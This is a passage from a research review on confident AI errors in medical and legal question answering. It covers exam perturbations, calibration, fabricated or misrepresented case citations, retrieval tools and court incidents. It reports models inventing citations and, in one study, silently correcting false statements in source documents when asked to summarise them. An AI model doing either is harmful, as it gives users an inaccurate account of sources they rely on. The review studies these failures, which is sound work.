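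| Model | Right, original | Right, altered | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 |

These counts come from the paper's table, but the text lists three of the drops under different models. GPT-4o must have missed the altered versions of at least 25 questions whose originals it had answered correctly. The two models designed for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

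The altered version is harder than the original, for people as well as models. In the original, a model can compare the options and choose the best, but in the altered version it has to reject every specific diagnosis or treatment on the list. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both, which is too strict given this difference, and they did not test any people. Their result shows that a high exam score can depend on the right answer being listed. It is weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant wording, because the options are part of the question.

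### Rewording the whole question

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) come closest to the CHOKE design. They gave six models 150 MedQA questions, ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and asked for a stated confidence with every answer. They also told GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each question three times, keeping all the clinical details.

| Model | Accuracy | Most common answer when repeated | Same answer after rewording |
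|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 96% | 90% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 92% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 83% | 70% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 73% | 49% |

Repeating the questions without rewording them would produce many of the changes in the last column, which affect between 10% and 51% of answers. If a model gives its most common answer in 92% of runs on average, two runs of the same question agree between 85% and 92% of the time, depending on how its inconsistent answers are spread over the questions. GPT-4o-mini's 84% is just below that range, and the figures for DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax and GLM-4.7 lie within the ranges calculated in the same way. If the comparison used single runs at the same temperature, paraphrasing may have had little effect on most models.

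Bolla and colleagues conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of reliability. They tested the reasons models give for their answers by removing each clinical concept a model had cited and checking whether its answer changed. It changed for only 23% of the concepts. The more consistent a model's answers to a question were, the less often removing a concept changed them. But a model whose answers vary will change its answer more often after any edit, partly by chance. Exam questions also often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may reach the same answer after one is removed. The finding is a reason to distrust the models' explanations, but it does not show that consistent answers are wrong more often. In the table, the most consistent model is also the most accurate.

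The next table compares the experiments with what a CHOKE error requires.

| Study | What changed | Evidence that the model knew the answer | Measure of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourabathina and colleagues | tone, typos, formatting, gender | no test of individual questions | none |
| Bedi and colleagues | correct option replaced | one answer to the original | none |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | warning added, or correct option replaced | one answer to the plain question | stated confidence and token probability |
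| Kim, Podlasek and colleagues | misleading cue built into the question | assumed from the level of difficulty | agreement over 15 runs |
| Bolla and colleagues | whole question paraphrased | ten runs, not used as a knowledge test | stated confidence and agreement |

Bolla and colleagues could get much closer with the data they have. They could select the questions that a model answered correctly in all ten runs, find the paraphrases of those questions that led to a wrong answer, and check the confidence the model stated for each wrong answer. To measure computed certainty as well, they would need to run those paraphrases several times.

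### One case and the decision it affects

One of their questions describes a girl born at 38 weeks with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The model has to choose what further evaluation will most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, with a confidence of 85, and linked the features to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22. The answer fits the case well. On one of the three paraphrases, the model instead chose a deletion on chromosome 5, which causes a different syndrome.

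Parathyroid hormone maintains blood calcium, and a newborn with too little calcium can have seizures. A doctor who follows the first answer will check the baby's calcium and test for the deletion on chromosome 22, while one who follows the second may order the wrong genetic test and think of calcium only when symptoms appear.

Suppose the hospital has a specialist review any answer with a stated confidence below 80. The first answer would skip review. Bolla and colleagues do not give the confidence for the second, but they report a "confidence drift" of 5 for the question. If this is the average change over the three paraphrases, the second answer's confidence was at least 70 and could easily have been above 80. Both answers might then skip review, even though they lead to different tests. Comparing the answers to several wordings would have exposed the conflict, because the other two paraphrases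 still produced the first answer.

The extract printed by Bolla and colleagues suggests that the clinical content differed between versions, although they describe it as identical. The original names a small jaw and a cleft palate, while the paraphrase that changed the answer mentions only "distinct facial features". A cleft palate is a clue to DiGeorge syndrome, so the model may have changed its answer because information was missing, not because the wording was different. The case is therefore not a clear example of a CHOKE error. The hazard is still realistic, since one doctor's notes may list each feature and another's may summarise them just as vaguely.

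### Whether readers catch the errors

If a score fails to flag a wrong answer, the reader is the last safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well people spot false medical answers. They had GPT-3.5 write deliberately false answers to questions from health websites and the public, mixed these with sound answers, and recruited 30 people with medical training and 30 without. The paper calls the medical group "experts", but it included both students and graduates, so their level of training varied widely.

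The researchers scored each group by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, gives equal weight to false and correct answers, and has a maximum of 1. The medical group scored 0.70, the lay group 0.57 and GPT-4 0.56. The medical group did well by checking trusted references such as the website of Britain's National Health Service, but even they did worse on questions sent in by the public than on neatly worded ones. All the participants knew they were looking for errors, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer at home, or a doctor clearing a queue of draft messages, has less reason to look for them.

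Finding a false answer when asked to is different from declining to act on one. Researchers could measure reliance by giving clinicians or patients the same wrong recommendation, stated with different levels of confidence, and recording what they decide to do. Boie and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty. That supports showing users a model's uncertainty, but there is little uncertainty to show when a model makes a CHOKE error.

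Wrong advice can also mislead the model itself later in a conversation. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, planted false or misleading statements in medical dialogues and in questions about case reports to make 4,695 tests, which 60 physicians helped check. In one dialogue, a patient reports severe chest pain and sweating. The original reply urges an emergency call, but the altered one blames stress and suggests resting at home. The patient then asks how best to rest. A safe answer must correct the earlier advice and tell the patient to get emergency care.

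Hallucination rates ranged from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0%. These rates probably measure the share of grading criteria that replies failed, not the share of replies that were wrong. In the paper's illustration, a reply that meets two of its three criteria gets a rate of 0.33, so a rate of 29.1% could describe many replies that are partly right. Lu and colleagues chose traps that would provoke errors, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

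## Certainty as a guide to reliability in law

A legal answer usually has two parts, a conclusion and the authorities that support it, and either can be wrong while the other is right. Lawyers should depend less than doctors on how certain a model seems, because anyone with access to a law library or database can look up the authorities, but people often don't check them.

### Kinds of wrong legal answer

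A US case citation such as *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309 (2003), gives the parties, the volume and first page in a series of law reports, and the year. The simplest error is an invented case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, distinguishes invented cases from misrepresentation, where the case exists but doesn't support the claim. In a real example of misrepresentation, a court filing cited *Zubulake* correctly but attributed to it the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable", which does not appear in the opinion. The sentence reflects principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss, so a lawyer who knew them might not be suspicious.

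Answers about legislation can cite the wrong article, an article number that doesn't exist, or an article that the legislature has repealed. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) distinguishes these errors in a test on Saudi and EU data protection law. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 60% of the test questions correctly and fabricated an answer to 24%, although the prompt always allowed it to say it was unsure.

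A wrong conclusion is the hardest error to identify because a legal question may have several defensible answers. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that comparing a model's answer with a lawyer's does not establish whether the model's answer is correct, since another lawyer might answer differently. The trivia experiments counted every mismatch with a reference answer as a hallucination, and doing the same in law would therefore mislabel many more answers.

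### Why a citation persuades

An invented citation looks just like a real one. A writer can add "probably" to a sentence, but a citation gives a volume and page number with no sign of doubt, and this precision suggests that someone has read the case. Verma cites earlier work that found that fluent legal text encourages people to rely on it even when its claims lack support.

Checking a citation also takes more work than it seems. A database search quickly shows whether a case exists, but finding out whether the case supports a claim means reading the relevant page and understanding the argument. A model can write a brief with dozens of citations in seconds, and each one needs this check.

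*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Most (81.6%) knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 52.6% said they only sometimes checked a model's output. Students who had come across several fake citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. These encounters may make students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to notice fakes.

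### Certainty and accuracy in early models

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether certainty is a guide to legal accuracy. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and gave four models 14 tasks. These ranged in difficulty from identifying whether a case exists to stating its central holding, the legal principle for which later courts cite it. On direct questions with checkable answers, GPT-4 had the lowest error rate, at 58%, and Llama 2 had the highest, at 88%.

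For five of the tasks, the researchers had no reference answers, so they asked each question twice at a temperature of 1 and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses any wrong answer that a model repeats, so it is most likely to miss errors made with high certainty. For example, GPT-4's measured hallucination rate was only 8% on questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision, because it tended to say that the litigation had ended, even though the Court sends many cases back to lower courts.

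Dahl and colleagues measured certainty by drawing ten answers at a temperature of 1 and calculating how often they agreed with the greedy answer. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

Results differ widely between the tasks behind these averages. The last column of the table adds the calibration error to the share of correct answers, which gives the average certainty if all of the error comes from overconfidence. Dahl and colleagues report that the models were overconfident throughout, though a few of PaLM 2's results can only come from underconfidence.

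| Model and question | Wrong | Calibration error | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2: citation of an appeals court case | 100% | 0.004 | under 1% |
| GPT-4: author of a Supreme Court opinion | 80% | 0.443 | 64% |
| GPT-4: which appeals court decided a case | 49% | 0.362 | 87% |
| Llama 2: whether a Supreme Court case exists, after three sample questions | 100% | 0.998 | over 99% |

PaLM 2 got every citation wrong, but it almost never gave the same one twice, so repeating the query would have exposed nearly all of these errors, even though each citation looked precise. Llama 2 labeled every real case as nonexistent and gave the same answer when queried again, so repetition would have caught almost none of its errors.

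GPT-4's answers about authors are a middle case. Dahl and colleagues attribute models' poor calibration on such questions to naming the best-known possibilities too often. For instance, Llama 2 favoured Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion. This resembles the strong associations that Cheang and colleagues found behind some confident errors, though Dahl and colleagues did not look inside the models.

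### Stated confidence in newer systems

John and colleagues tested three consumer products in early 2026: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, the search engine Perplexity, and Meta AI in WhatsApp. They wrote 60 scenarios based on Indian contract law and asked each product for a verdict, the legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Their main measure is the share of all questions that a system answered wrongly with a confidence of 9 or 10.

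A lawyer who trusts only the most confident answers needs to know what share of those answers are wrong. John and colleagues don't report that share, but the last column gives its minimum, calculated as if every right answer also scored 9 or 10.

| System | Wrong answers out of 60 | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Minimum share wrong among answers at 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 7% |
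| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 16% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 32% |

Meta AI was highly confident in all 19 of its wrong answers, so no confidence threshold up to 9 would have caught any of them. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have contributed to this confidence, because it told each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. The study used only 60 scenarios, so ChatGPT's figure is based on just four errors.

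All three systems did worst on ten scenarios about specific relief (remedies that make a party carry out a contract), an area of law that Parliament reformed in 2018. In one, a buyer hires someone else to complete a deal without first giving the seller written notice. The amended law requires at least 30 days' notice, but Perplexity made up a "7-day cure period". John and colleagues suggest that the large number of older judgments outweighs the newer rule, though they could not examine the models to confirm this. They also did not test whether the systems could state the 30-day rule when asked directly. If Perplexity did so every time, its answer to the scenario would look much more like a CHOKE error.

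### When the right authority is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested newer models on CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case and normally describes its holding in brackets. The model sees the excerpt without this description and must choose the right holding from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none" to every question.

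Six models that generate text still picked a holding in many of the questions where none was correct. The rate ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86%, with GPT-6 Luna at 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81%. In one question, about a remedy in a bankruptcy appeal, all six chose the substitute holding. The models ran with little reasoning, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning setting, so these results may not apply to the strongest systems or to the same models with more time to reason.

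Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The probability they gave to "none" distinguished questions that had a correct holding from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89, close to the range for token probability on medical exam questions. Jev, the most cautious of the four, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions without a correct one, but rejected the right holding in 26% of the questions that had one.

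Good calibration did not prevent these errors. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate Jev's probabilities, which cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.504 to 0.025. The trained model still picked a holding in 31% of the questions where none was correct. A user could set a stricter threshold, but would then reject more correct holdings.

Using one model to check another helped more. Gemini alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of a test set. The rate fell to 9.4% when the system accepted an answer only if one of the decision models agreed. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The reviewer's full workload would be larger, because this figure excludes questions the system was right to flag.

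The strongest models could identify a case's holding from its citation alone in about three out of four questions, so they apparently knew many of the cases, and some of their wrong picks may be CHOKE errors. However, the experiment changed the question itself and not just the text around it, as did the medical experiments that removed the correct option. Demir could get closer to a CHOKE test by selecting cases whose holdings a model reliably identifies, leaving the options intact and adding irrelevant text to the excerpt.

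### Repeating and rewording legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented and had a model summarise the facts and both sides' arguments. They then asked three models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

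A temperature of 0 should produce the same answer each time. The researchers aren't certain why it did not, but small differences in how computers round numbers are one possible cause. A legal expert compared pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme state explicitly that they measured stability, not confidence. Agreement between samples can serve as a certainty score at higher temperatures, but at temperature 0 even a nearly undecided model should ideally name the same party all 20 times.

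Stability was also a poor guide to the court's decision. Claude was stable on 447 questions, but its answers overall agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time. Depending on how it did on the unstable questions, between about 48% and 59% of its stable answers matched the court's. A lawyer who got the same answer from Claude 20 times would therefore have learned little about how the court had ruled. The answers that differed from the court's are not hallucinations in the way an invented case is, because disagreeing with the majority is not necessarily an error when a judge did the same.

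The results also show a limit of using a second model to check the first. GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other 79% of the time, far more often than either agreed with the court. The summaries may have favoured one side, or the models may have learned similar patterns from similar data. In either case, their agreement would be weak evidence that both were right.

Dahl and colleagues come closer to the CHOKE design, because they changed only the text around each question and also measured the model's certainty. They asked the same questions with and without three sample questions. Without the samples, Llama 2 wrongly denied that 30% of the Supreme Court cases existed. With the samples, it denied that any of the cases existed, with nearly complete certainty. Most of these errors were therefore on questions it had not got wrong before.

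Llama 2's earlier answers do not show that it knew the cases. All the cases were real, so a model could get every answer right by always saying "yes", and Dahl and colleagues found that models tended to say "yes" even for invented cases. A fairer test would use a question that is hard to guess, such as who wrote an opinion, and repeat it in a plain format first.

Sample questions can also make a model answer when it would otherwise decline. Asked for a quotation from an appeals court case, GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 0% without samples and 100% with them. The model is very unlikely to have memorised passages from 5,000 mostly obscure opinions, and Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as a non-hallucination. It must therefore have refused in nearly every case until the samples showed it the expected kind of answer. Overall, though, they report no substantial difference between prompts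 with and without samples.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* changes the wording more by asking each of its 120 questions in both Arabic and English. It scores whether the answers are right or fabricated but doesn't measure certainty, so it could reveal inconsistency between the languages but not whether a certainty score would have identified the unreliable answers.

### Research tools that retrieve sources

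Commercial legal research tools use retrieval, which should prevent many fabrications. Suppliers had claimed that it "avoids" hallucinations or guarantees "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of such tools, with methods set in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so between 17% and 33% of the time.

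A tool that finds real cases can still misrepresent them. To test whether models can detect such errors, Verma gave them a passage of legal text and the page it cites, then asked whether the page supports the claim. He replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some passages, and kept the case but changed the page number in others.

The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. When they missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page dealt with the same topic. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

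Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. GPT-4o caught 61% of the citations to the wrong page of a court opinion but also rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong-page citations and rejected only 4% of the valid ones. When told to check for support on the cited page itself, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 citations in court opinions point to the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with reasoning would flag about 30 of them, along with about 124 valid citations, so only about one warning in five would be justified. Some of the errors it appears to miss may actually be valid citations, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The models answered yes or no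 and gave a reason, so the results do not show whether a certainty score would have identified the citations they wrongly accepted.

### Sources that models silently correct

Retrieval can also fail when a model has the right document but changes its content. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, studied cases where the source contains a false statement and the model replaces it with a true one without saying so. In their example, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a teacher asks a model to summarize it. The model's summary describes him as Chinese, so the teacher never sees the mistake.

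This is almost the reverse of a CHOKE error, because the model states the correct fact when its task was to report what the document says. Lawyers often need the original error. If a contract names the wrong company or a witness gives an impossible date, the dispute may be about that mistake.

Li and colleagues changed names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them, rephrase them or answer questions about them. In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original detail in just over 5% of cases, about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 11.8% for details in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% for those in the last quarter. This pattern could matter for contracts, which usually name the parties at the start, but it may occur only because Wikipedia articles put key facts first.

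The 5% appears to be a share of all the changed details, including those the summary left out. If summaries mentioned only 40% of the changed details, the model would have silently corrected about one in eight of those it mentioned. Telling the model to use only the given text roughly halved the rate. The researchers blame the model's overconfidence in what it has learned, but they measured which details appeared in the output, not the model's certainty. They did not test court documents or ask for word-for-word copies, and either could give a different rate.

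Models can also repeat a mistake that the authorities have since corrected. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), which covers EU law, internet standards and retracted science, tested five models on 59 questions whose answers differ between the published text and its official correction. The models answered without any documents. They gave neither version in 57% of the 295 answers, and only one answer said explicitly that the model did not know. When they gave one of the two versions, it was the erroneous one 45% of the time.

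On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. One concerned an EU regulation on plastics that touch food. The models said that a certain test was not mandatory, which matches the published text, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. Comparing the models' answers would not have exposed this error, because the models had probably all learned from the same faulty text. Such errors may come with high certainty, but they are CHOKE errors only if the model also gives the corrected rule when asked plainly.

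### False citations in court

Demir describes an October 2, 2026 order in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tool is a specialist product that searches real sources, not a general chatbot.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations. Demir counted 2,203 matters in it on October 19, 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The database includes judges' own orders, so some of the false material had passed every check before publication.

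More people now use language models and courts have learned what to look for, so the rising count does not show that models are getting worse. But there is little sign that newer models have solved the problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, whom Demir cites, compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent fall in invented citations. Some authorities are tightening their rules. Texas, for example, has proposed that anyone who signs a filing be taken to declare that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

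Court records rarely show whether the model knew the right answer or how certain it was, so these matters cannot be counted as CHOKE errors. A ruling may reproduce the false citation and name the product, but courts have no reason to report token probabilities or the model's answers to rewordings of the question. The user may also have caused the error by asking for a case to support a claim that no court has accepted, so that no correct citation existed.

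Misrepresented cases would be easier to investigate, because a real opinion exists to compare with the claim. Researchers could test the same model on what the case decided. If it passed, they could rerun the prompt that produced the false claim and measure the model's certainty. They would need the user's full conversation and access to the same version of the model, which the supplier may already have replaced.
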